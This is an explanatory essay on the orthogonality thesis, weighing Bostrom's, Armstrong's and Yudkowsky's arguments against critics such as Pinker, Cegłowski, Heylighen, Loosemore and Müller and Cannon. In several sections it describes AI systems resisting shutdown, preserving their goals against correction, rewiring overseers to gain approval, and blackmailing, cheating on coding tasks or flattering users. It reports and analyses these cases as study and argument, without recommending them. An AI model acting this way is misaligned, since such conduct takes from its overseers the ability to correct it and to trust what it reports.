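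Someone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have goal G must therefore say that this designer would fail, that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are. But as he acknowledges, they all follow from the claim that no such agent can exist. Someone with a good reason to believe that claim would accept the rest, just as someone who knows that perpetual motion is impossible will predict that a million years of work on it would fail.

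Armstrong then turns to machines that people could build. Humans have an enormous range of motives, and if we can build a machine with human-level abilities, we could probably give it most of them. To go further, Armstrong uses the example of a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost anything. Their final goal is to stay alive, and their instrumental goal is whatever the gunman demands. A single machine could combine both roles, with one part that checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and punishes the other part if it isn't. The part that punishes can be quite stupid, and the machine as a whole will still pursue paperclips with all the intelligence of the other part.

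That machine has paperclips as a final goal by Armstrong's informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A critic could reply that the machine's only clever part has survival as its goal and would disarm the other part given the chance. The example works best if we care only about what the whole machine does.

For superhuman machines, Armstrong's most interesting argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a given action. It goes like this:

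1. People can build an Oracle.
2. People can build a human-level AI with goal G.
3. The human-level AI can ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and take the one that best achieves G.
4. The two together are a superintelligent system with goal G.

Armstrong infers that if the orthogonality thesis is wrong, Oracles are impossible. That is too strong, because a critic could instead reject the second step and say that even a human-level AI couldn't keep goal G for long. The third step is also incomplete. Suppose a beginner at chess has an Oracle that can say whether any given move leads to a win. There are usually only a few dozen legal moves, so the beginner can ask about all of them and play perfectly. But if the beginner wants to cure a disease, there is no list of possible actions to go through, and the right one may involve a molecule the beginner would never think of.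 The Oracle would evaluate ideas superbly, but the beginner would still have to come up with them.

The obvious repair is to let the beginner ask, "Which plan would work best?" The Oracle then has to invent plans as well as judge them, for any goal it is asked about. Critics who think real intelligence includes good judgement about goals could say that no Oracle would do this for paperclips, but they would have to explain why a system that can plan the best way to make a million paperclips for a stationery company couldn't plan the best way to make a trillion for nobody. The repaired argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intelligence by itself forces a mind to have sensible goals, though less of a problem for someone who thinks such an Oracle can't be built.

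Even if all of these arguments work, a paperclip maximiser might be less efficient than other minds. In the discussion under Arbital's article, Yudkowsky counts the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that 99 per cent confidence in this is much too high. Systems that simply want to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage, or a complex goal might always take some extra effort to pursue. Christiano adds that if the thesis fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. So intelligence might limit what a mind can want, and humane goals might be among those ruled out.

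### How the same definition can reassure

Others argue that we should worry less because intelligence comes without any particular wants. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that intelligence has to be defined relative to goals. He thinks people who expect clever machines to take over wrongly assume that intelligence brings a will to power because the two happen to go together in humans.

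The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to try to dominate one another. In a passage LeCun quoted in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, they compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to fight.

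Bostrom can agree with all of this. If intelligence doesn't bring any wants with it, it doesn't bring a love of power or any concern for people. His worry about power doesn't depend on machines having an urge for it. He points out that people have no "drive" to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine might avoid being switched off for the same sort of reason. To conclude that clever machines won't seek power from the fact that they have no instinct for it, Pinker and LeCun need to add that the goals people give to machines won't make power useful.

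Pinker also says that a system which single-mindedly made paperclips, oblivious to goals such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He seems to be using "intelligence" more broadly here than in his own definition. A machine could know that people object to becoming paperclips, and predict how they would try to prevent it, without sharing their objection. If "oblivious" means the machine doesn't know about the objection, then it is missing important facts and is stupid, but if it means the machine doesn't care, its skill at achieving its own goal is unaffected.

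The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" is part of the problem. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which go with a sense of self and an urge to survive, from the narrow targets that programmers set. A language model does nothing when nobody is using it. This is a fair description of a model on its own, but not of the AI agents that people now leave to work on long tasks. Even if an agent's objective is narrow and comes from a user, the agent can pursue it in ways the user wouldn't like.

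Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has developed the most detailed alternative. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world with superintelligent abilities but no single superintelligent agent. Separate services translate books, design engines, prove theorems and develop new services. A *Book Review* of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of a future Google Translate that can translate hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns with ease, but is still a translation app.

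Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this picture. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence and stopping. Instrumental convergence applies only to goals with no fixed limit in time or scope. A system that has to translate a sentence in the next two seconds gains nothing from acquiring a power station. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in this way, and that developers can train systems not to waste effort on anything else.

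But a narrow goal doesn't guarantee a narrow plan. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess might try to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The limits have to cover time and resources as well as the subject. Drexler also describes a dangerous case in which a learning system has full access to the internet and is told to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause it. The technology doesn't rule this out, so the reassuring conclusion depends on people choosing limited tasks and keeping the limits in place.

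In a later essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that intelligence is better thought of as a resource that people can direct than as a creature with its own aims. Drexler accepts convergence arguments, but only for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them. The essay adds that people who expect danger need a claim about all sufficiently capable AI, whereas Drexler needs only to show that some designs stay limited and steerable. People who say disaster is inevitable do need such a claim, but people who say only that it is a serious risk don't, since one badly designed system might be enough.

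The definition is compatible with all of these views, and each needs something more to reach its conclusion:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the definition |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence with an odd goal could exist | Wanting something pointless doesn't badly damage a mind's ability to predict and plan |
| People may well build one | Evidence that real methods of building AI produce odd goals and that developers won't catch them in time |
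| Clever machines won't seek power | The goals they end up with don't make power useful |
| Services can provide superintelligent abilities safely | Tasks have firm limits, and the services don't add up to an agent without limits |

### How "could" turns into "probably will"

Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis is about which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. It doesn't show that a mind's intelligence gives no clue to its goals, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest this because people often use it in statistics to mean "uncorrelated". Any adult height can go with any native language, but Dutch speakers are still taller on average than Indonesian speakers. Similarly, every pairing of intelligence and goals might be possible even if nearly all the superintelligent systems that people built had similar goals.

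Even if there are vastly more odd goals than humane ones, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will almost certainly have an odd one, as some people argue, because engineers don't choose goals at random. Most objects that fit in an oven aren't food, but we still expect to find food in a stranger's oven because people choose what to put there. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI: if designers can reliably give a machine the goal they intend, we can predict its goal by finding out who they are and what they want. The likelihood of an odd goal therefore depends mainly on how reliably designers can do this, which we can't infer from the orthogonality thesis.

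Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals is easy to misread. The arguments support the claim that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but not that we should expect almost any pairing. Most of Armstrong's arguments about superhuman machines oppose the view that every superintelligence we could design would end up with one of a few goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect most superintelligences to have decent goals, because most developers want them to. Armstrong recognises this elsewhere in the paper, saying that the first AIs will come from particular teams with particular aims and that the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams not to count on intelligence to make a machine good.

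Critics make the same mistake in the other direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. "Unrealistic" is a judgement about likelihood, but the argument is about how intelligence and values are connected in living things. Even if they are always connected to some extent, a machine could be full of values that people find bizarre. Pinker, too, calls the paperclip machine stupid and, in the same sentence, says that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. The second claim could be right even if the first is wrong, and it needs evidence about how societies behave.

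Tarsney concludes more cautiously that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before releasing such a system that it won't seek power. This removes one reason for feeling safe, but it doesn't quantify the danger.

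## The objection that complex minds have complex motives

Many people who hear about the paperclip maximiser feel that anything so clever would want more than paperclips. Maciej Cegłowski argued for this view in a 2016 talk published on Idle Words. "Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations", he says, and he suggests that having them may be part of what intelligence is. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which he describes as the belief that a machine could discuss Shakespeare with you intelligently and then turn you into paperclips for the iron in your body. In his account of the thesis, nobody could talk the machine out of it, any more than one person could convince another that pain is pleasant.

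Cegłowski illustrates the point with a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. An inventor builds a robot to fetch butter, and the robot asks what its purpose is. The inventor answers that its purpose is to pass butter, and the robot stares at its hands in despair. Cegłowski thinks a real paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them on the internet instead of destroying the universe.

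Cegłowski also argues in the talk that we shouldn't assume a brilliant machine would want to improve itself or conquer the galaxy. He once had a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met, and who did nothing except smoke cannabis and play the computer game World of Warcraft. Such a machine, he suggests, might use its enormous powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

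Not all of these examples help Cegłowski. The butter robot despairs because the scriptwriters gave it a human wish for a meaningful life, and a robot that wanted only to pass butter would have been happy with the answer. (Whether any general intelligence would come to question its purpose is a separate objection.) The poet is less dangerous than the paperclip maximiser, but a mind devoted to writing poems about paperclips still has an odd goal. The roommate is closer to evidence for Bostrom, since he used a first-rate mind for something other people found pointless.

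Matthew Gray responded to the talk in a 2017 piece for MIRI. He agrees that humans don't try to maximise anything, and takes this as a hopeful sign that engineers could design machines with limited aims. But he doesn't expect machines to be lazy by default. Developers make money from systems that solve more problems more quickly, and nobody would pay for a system that did nothing but play World of Warcraft perfectly. A company would presumably retrain an AI that neglected its work.

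### Every known mind has many motives

The simplest evidence for Cegłowski's claim is that every highly intelligent mind we know of wants many things, and these often conflict. People want both to eat the cake and to lose weight, and which they choose depends on how hungry they are.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) contrasts two designs for a mind. One reasons with explicit logical statements and picks the action that scores highest on a utility function. The other has no central calculation, and its decisions emerge from many weak influences that pull against one another until they settle. Nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while Loosemore counted about seven billion of the second, the number of people alive.

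Seven billion people with complex motives are less evidence than they seem, because they all belong to one species with one evolutionary history and so aren't independent examples. Cegłowski himself gives an example of how such reasoning can fail. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle does. Evolution could produce the motorcycle only by producing human engineers first. A powerful mind with a single final goal might also be something that engineers could make and evolution couldn't make directly. Language models didn't evolve, but they learned from human writing, so their variety of human-like concerns isn't independent evidence either.

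Gray's main reply is that a mind can be complex in some respects and simple in others. A highly intelligent system probably does need a complicated understanding of the world and of which strategies work, but this complexity doesn't have to extend to its goals. He compares it to a company that tries to maximise its net present value, which is the value today of all the money it expects to receive and spend:

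NPV = Σ C(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here C(t) is the money coming in minus the money going out in year t, and r is the yearly rate at which the company discounts future money. Suppose a factory would cost £100 million now and bring in £60 million after one year and another £60 million after two. At a rate of 10 per cent, those receipts are worth £54.5 million and £49.6 million today, so the factory's net present value is about £4.1 million and the company should build it. The goal can be written on one line, but working out whether the factory would bring in £60 million a year might take a hundred engineers, lawyers and market researchers.

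The comparison with a company shows that a simple objective can organise a lot of complicated thinking. But people do the company's thinking, and they also want higher pay, interesting work and time at home. A critic could say that the company's intelligence depends on minds with complex motives, and that many real companies drift away from maximising value because of those motives. So the comparison shows that complicated plans don't imply complicated goals, but it doesn't establish that a single brilliant mind could want only one thing.

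A complex mind can have simple motives. Bostrom accepts that a very simple mind might not be able to hold a complex goal, which may be why it is tempting to infer that a complex mind must have complex ones. But a large mind has plenty of room for a simple goal, just as a lorry large enough to carry a grand piano can also carry a single envelope.

### Values as a guide to what matters

A better argument would explain *why* intelligent minds have many motives, and show that the reason applies to machines too. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel attempts this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living thing must feed and repair itself to survive, so it has to distinguish what helps it from what harms it. Even a single cell has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out poison. More complex animals have what Heylighen, following Donald Campbell, calls "vicarious selectors",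 inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting harmful actions before they kill the animal. For example, a dislike of bitter tastes can make an animal spit out poisonous berries.

Over time, evolution added pain, thirst, fear, curiosity and many other motives. They deal with different problems over different timescales, and Heylighen stresses that no part of the animal adds them up into a single utility. For example, an animal creeping towards food may hear a twig crack, and fear then takes over from hunger.

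This explains why animals have many motives, but machines don't have to find berries. Heylighen therefore adds an argument about what any intelligence needs in order to cope with the real world:

1. No agent can examine every possible course of action. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns make roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences.
2. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. The difficulty of doing this is known in AI as the frame problem.
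3. Values tell the agent what is relevant, as when an animal notices food and danger and hardly sees the rest of the scene.
4. One overriding goal can't do this job, because checking how every possible step affects the goal would bring back the impossible search.
5. So a mind obsessed with one goal couldn't be intelligent enough to take over the world.

Heylighen imagines a paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then how its solutions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but brings rust.

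The fourth step is the weak one. Chess programs beat the best humans without examining 10^88 sequences. They estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win and concentrate on the most promising ones. A paperclip maximiser could learn in a similar way that rust, power cuts and angry neighbours hinder paperclip production. It would then have many values in Heylighen's sense, but all of them would be instrumental.

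Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world, and that rules of thumb which work there rarely carry over to other problems. This is true, but it makes planning hard whatever the goal. A machine that wanted to build hospitals would also face unforeseen obstacles such as termites. A paperclip maximiser only needs plans that work better than those of whoever is trying to stop it. It doesn't need to deal with every obstacle in advance, any more than a baker does before opening a shop.

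There is also a gap between Heylighen's account of animals and his conclusion about AI. He says that AI has no values of its own, since it doesn't have to keep itself alive, and that language models have values only because they learned them from human writing and from people's reactions to their answers. So he is relying on imitation of humans to keep these systems decent, and the evolutionary story doesn't apply to a powerful system that learned in some other way.

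Heylighen imagines asking a very intelligent language model to design a system for maximising paperclip production. He argues that even if the model discovered a way to turn living tissue into paperclips, it wouldn't suggest using people, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step. He puts the probability at zero. This seems too confident, partly because he also describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss. Blackmail is a plausible next step in human terms, which is why Heylighen wants developers to train models not to take it.

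Even if Heylighen is right about language models, that doesn't refute the possibility claim, because the orthogonality thesis, as Arbital states it, isn't meant to hold for every way of building a mind. Heylighen's argument matters more for the likelihood claim, because people are actually building language models, which contain many human concerns.

His account also suggests how a mind might acquire many *final* goals. A liking for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but people now eat sweets because they enjoy them. In the same way, a machine that learned to dislike rust because rust ruins paperclips might come to dislike it for its own sake. If so, a machine that learned its skills could easily end up with the complex motives Cegłowski expects. Those motives would reflect whatever had been useful during its training, which might have little to do with what people care about.

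### Machines too literal to be dangerous

Loosemore writes about machines that follow a goal to an absurd conclusion. The "maverick nanny" of the title is instructed to make people happy, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In a similar story by Yudkowsky, programmers train a machine to recognise smiling faces as a sign of happiness, and it fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the story assumes a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

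Loosemore builds on Hibbard's objection by arguing that any intelligent machine would know its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to stop searching before it has considered everything. Suppose the programmers point this out and tell the nanny that the dopamine plan is such a mistake. The story works only if the nanny answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the underlying assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no context can make it reconsider.

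A machine that followed this doctrine while knowing that it made mistakes would contradict itself. If it was this bad at understanding its own instructions, it would probably be bad at many other things, including outwitting people who wanted to switch it off. Loosemore predicts that it would notice the problem and redesign itself to take much more context into account. He also accuses Legg and Hutter of sleight of hand, because their definition lets people call such a machine intelligent.

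The usual reply is that the machine might know exactly what its makers meant and not care. Suppose the programmers wanted a machine that would make people happy, but accidentally built one that wants high dopamine levels in human brains. If they object when it puts people on a dopamine drip, the machine can correctly believe both that they meant something else and that the drip will raise dopamine levels. It has made no mistake about the world, so knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes gives it no reason to stop. Learning how it came to have this goal need not change the goal either, just as people who learn why humans evolved a taste for sugar usually still want cake.

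People, too, can understand others without caring about them. A good con artist has to know what the victim hopes for and fears, often better than the victim's friends do, and uses this knowledge to take the victim's money.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a mind that always takes whichever action leads to the most cubes. It could learn to work out which action is morally best and get top marks in an ethics exam, but its answers wouldn't affect what it did. Similarly, they say an alien could learn to predict which jokes people will laugh at without finding any of them funny.

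Loosemore's prediction that the machine would redesign itself has a similar problem, because the machine would have to prefer the new design by its present standards. A machine that wants dopamine has reason to correct errors in its predictions, since those errors lead to less dopamine, but not to give the programmers' wishes more weight, which would mean fewer drips.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagree about a possible safeguard, in which the machine checks its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky worries that it might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check first would do that before checking. The answer depends on the machine's exact goal. Rewiring the programmers without asking would achieve the goal of making them satisfied, but would clearly violate the goal of asking permission before doing anything drastic. Better reasoning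 would help the machine achieve whichever goal it had, but wouldn't replace that goal with the other.

Loosemore's argument is stronger when a machine receives its goal as a sentence and acts on its best understanding of what the speaker meant. In that case the dopamine drip would be a misunderstanding, and a machine that misunderstood people this badly wouldn't be able to do much. Many current AI agents do take their objectives in ordinary words, and language models are good at working out what people mean, so these agents are not much like a genie who grants wishes with idiotic literalness. But wanting to do what the speaker meant is itself a motive that developers have to give the machine, and they have to start doing so before it is intelligent enough to help them.

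### Complex motives can be odd too

Simple and complex goals can each be humane or odd. "Humane" here means that the goal reflects things people think worth caring about.

| | Humane | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Wanting only that nobody gets malaria | Wanting only as many paperclips as possible |
| **Complex** | Wanting what a kind doctor wants for patients, family, friends and the wider world | Wanting hundreds of unrelated things, such as stones in prime-numbered piles and ships that hum at certain pitches |

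Cegłowski gives reasons to expect a complex mind to have complex or changeable goals, but no reason to expect those goals to be humane. Gray makes the same distinction and adds that a machine that ranked its plans by expected paperclips would still choose building a factory over writing poetry.

Even the top left cell isn't safe. A machine that cared only about preventing malaria might notice that without humans there would be no human cases. Heylighen compares this kind of failure to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would want to eat. Gray and Heylighen agree that human values are complex and that a simple substitute will probably leave out something important. So a machine may need complex goals to be good, but complex goals don't guarantee that it will be.

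Someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will have a simple humane goal, a 40 per cent chance of a simple odd one, and a 25 per cent chance of each complex kind. Their total for odd goals is 65 per cent. If Cegłowski's argument convinces them that simple goals are out of the question, that figure falls to 50 per cent, because they think the two complex kinds are equally likely. But someone who gave the same chances to simple goals, 5 per cent to complex humane goals and 45 per cent to complex odd ones would go from 85 per cent to 90. The argument lowers one person's estimate and raises the other's because it rules out simple goals without changing how likely a complex goal is to be odd.

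Some of the people most worried about AI already expect it to have complex goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the only preferences that training makes especially easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". They mean training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whichever direction improves its results. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that describes a mature AI's preferences as "complicated, practically impossible to predict", and almost certain not to match ours. Someone who replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that a real superintelligence would have complex motives is therefore agreeing with them.

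Barnett and colleagues, who are critics of the book, raise an objection that does concern the bottom row. Yudkowsky and Soares present AI misbehaviour as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues argue that all of this looks human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that most AI systems, like most people, behave well most of the time. If they are right, training tends to produce minds with familiar motives and faults.

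This would be a good reason to doubt that future systems will have odd goals, but it depends on how AI learns from people, not on how complex the resulting motives are. Human motives also aren't always humane. A dictator who loves opera, dotes on his grandchildren and has his rivals shot has motives as complex as anyone's, but we wouldn't want a superintelligence to share them.

### How much of the objection survives

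Apart from his suggestion about what "intelligence" means, Cegłowski says only that complex minds are *likely* to have complex motives, which allows for exceptions. Still, there is no known example of a highly general intelligence with one simple final goal, so the belief that one could exist rests on argument.

The objection is much stronger as a prediction about the systems people build. Gray wrote in 2017 that limited ambitions were unlikely by default because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". That made sense if designers were going to write down a quantity for the machine to maximise, as people do in game theory and economics. But developers of language models mostly train a system on an enormous variety of human writing and then adjust its behaviour, which seems much more likely to produce a jumble of dispositions than a single goal. It now looks doubtful that the first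 superintelligence will want only paperclips.

A jumble of values might also be safer. Heylighen argues that competing values hold one another in check, so an extreme plan that serves one meets opposition from the rest. This works when at least one of the values counts against the plan. A timber merchant, a quarry owner and a road builder deciding the future of a forest may argue for years, but none of them will argue for protecting the owls. Similarly, a machine with a hundred odd goals might hesitate over which to pursue, but never because of what would happen to people.

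A mind with so many motives might have at least a slight concern for people, and a superintelligence might be so rich that even a slight concern would leave us comfortable. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this in a dialogue between two alien birds, whose species feels deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that any advanced civilisation could easily spare the effort to get its nests right. The other replies that most aliens wouldn't have correct nests on their list of priorities at all, even at the bottom. This is a fair answer for a mind with no connection to ours, but it is less convincing for one that learned from billions of pages of human writing, in which people care about people all the time. Even so, such a mind may learn to describe that concern without learning to share it.

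Strange motives would not necessarily lead to disaster either. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems with alien motives might be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop machines smarter than us from seeking power.

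## The objection that general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Cegłowski's butter robot asks what its purpose is and doesn't like the answer. People sometimes do the same. A lawyer may decide at forty-five that defending tobacco companies isn't worthwhile, and retrain as a nurse. If people can judge their own goals and drop the bad ones, a machine that outperforms them in practically every field should be able to as well. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would then eventually conclude that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. This objection is separate from the one about complexity, since a mind could have hundreds of motives and never question any of them.

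### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon use this idea against the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival. As they reconstruct it, that argument has two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true if we read each in the right way, but that the right readings give "intelligence" two different meanings. Their case goes like this:

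1. The claim about losing control needs general intelligence. We expect to lose control of a machine that is like us but much more capable at nearly everything.
2. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.
3. If we read the thesis as being about general intelligence, it stops being credible, because a generally intelligent agent can reflect on its goals and revise them.
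4. If we read the claim about control as being about instrumental intelligence, it stops being credible too, because a purely instrumental system wouldn't get out of control.
5. So no single meaning makes both premises true, and we can't join them to reach the conclusion.

The mistake would be to confuse two senses of "intelligence", just as someone would confuse two senses of "bank" by inferring that the Thames lends money because it has banks. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and another part might still reject the goal.

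To support the fourth step, Müller and Cannon point out that programs already play Go far better than any human without threatening anyone. Such a program considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame", or view of what is relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a program could work out that it needs power to win at Go but couldn't ask whether anything matters more than winning.

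A Go program that widened its view only when doing so helped it win would have reason to think about power cuts, since they could stop it from winning. It would have little reason to ask whether Go is important, because the answer wouldn't help it win. It might study ethics to predict its opponents, but that wouldn't require it to judge its own goal.

### Four ways to keep an odd goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to act on reflection about its goals. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly. The human example shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence must. The table lists the mathematician Olle Häggström's replies on each of the four, from his 2021 paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

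| How the odd goal might survive | Häggström's reply |
|---|---|
| The machine can't reflect on its goals | Impossible by definition, since a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | It would often think about instrumental goals. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises its final goal | Nearly right: it would do so rarely or never, except in special situations |
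| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one | Impossible, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve |

The defence of the paperclip maximiser depends mainly on the third row. Suppose something prompts the machine to consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal nearly always results in more. This is goal stability, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity".

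The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Leaving probabilities aside, there are two ways to score a plan:

By the present goal: Σ U₀(oₜ)

By the goal of the time: Σ Uₜ(oₜ)

Here oₜ is what happens in year t, U₀ is the agent's utility function now, and Uₜ is the one it will have in year t. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a year, expects to run for ten years, and would make none if it switched to protecting forests. Judged by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 10,000 and switching scores 0, so it doesn't switch. An agent that scored each year by the goal it held that year could instead give itself a goal that any outcome satisfies perfectly, and then do nothing.

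*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "hedonistic" if they judge outcomes by the utility function they will have later, and "realistic" if they judge by their present one and consider how a change to it would affect their later behaviour. Only the realistic agents perform well when they can modify themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges by its present one and modifies itself only for a definite gain. People reason similarly about things they care about deeply. For example, most parents would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children and blissfully happy collecting stamps.

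### When an agent has reason to change its goal

Goal stability has exceptions, and Bostrom lists several:

- An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, so that they will trust it enough to make deals.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
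- Part of its utility function may cover a situation so unlikely that it isn't worth the memory.

Häggström adds a thought experiment in which a much more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that it would give in under both classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory that some people favour partly because it might protect an agent from this kind of blackmail.

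In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goals, not because it discovers that paperclips are pointless. Nothing guarantees that the new goal will be humane, since the kidnapper could equally have demanded a goal of making staples.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, more radically, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. There seems to be no moment at which she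 acts irrationally.

The critic answered that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. This seems right if she wants a blue wall. If she only wants to succeed at whatever goals she has at the time, losing one doesn't make her worse off. The co-author who replied to critics accepted that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons, and found it plausible that some AI systems will have self-preserving preferences. So goal stability applies to agents that judge the future by their present goals, and it remains possible to build agents that don't.

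### Does the reply assume that the goal is fixed?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper standard, and change its goal. Häggström answered that making paperclips would then never have been its final goal, and that its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". But on this answer, no agent could ever count as giving up its final goal because the goal was unworthy. Häggström later concedes that the reply has "a bit of circularity" to it, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

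This only slightly weakens the possibility claim, which requires only that one superintelligence could rank futures by how many paperclips they contain, including futures in which its goal has changed. Müller and Cannon themselves say that AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's work, cannot revise its reward function. Someone who thinks no such agent could be generally intelligent needs a better reason than that humans aren't like this.

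The assumption matters more to the likelihood claim. People don't seem to have one fixed final goal, and Bostrom remarks that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our true final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody loses through reasoning. A hunger striker overrides the desire for food but still has it. Dung also suggests that humans and machines may differ, because training may set an AI's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

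If the first superintelligence has a jumble of motives, it could well use some of them to criticise others. An employee who values both loyalty and honesty may give up loyalty after learning that the boss is a crook. Another employee with the same two values might give up honesty instead, so where reflection leads depends on where it starts and how strong each motive is. Häggström credits Armstrong with the picture of an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and perhaps eventually settling. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. If every sufficiently clever mind finds and follows the one true morality, it could settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case designers would need to start the machine near a good one.

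### Understanding a thought without accepting it

Müller and Cannon make their case with a list of thoughts that they say a superintelligent Go player couldn't have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Häggström replies that a thought might be accessible to a mind in two senses. The mind might be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it might also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, but more intelligence doesn't make every conclusion easier to reach. The conclusion that the moon is made of green cheese becomes harder to reach, because it is false.

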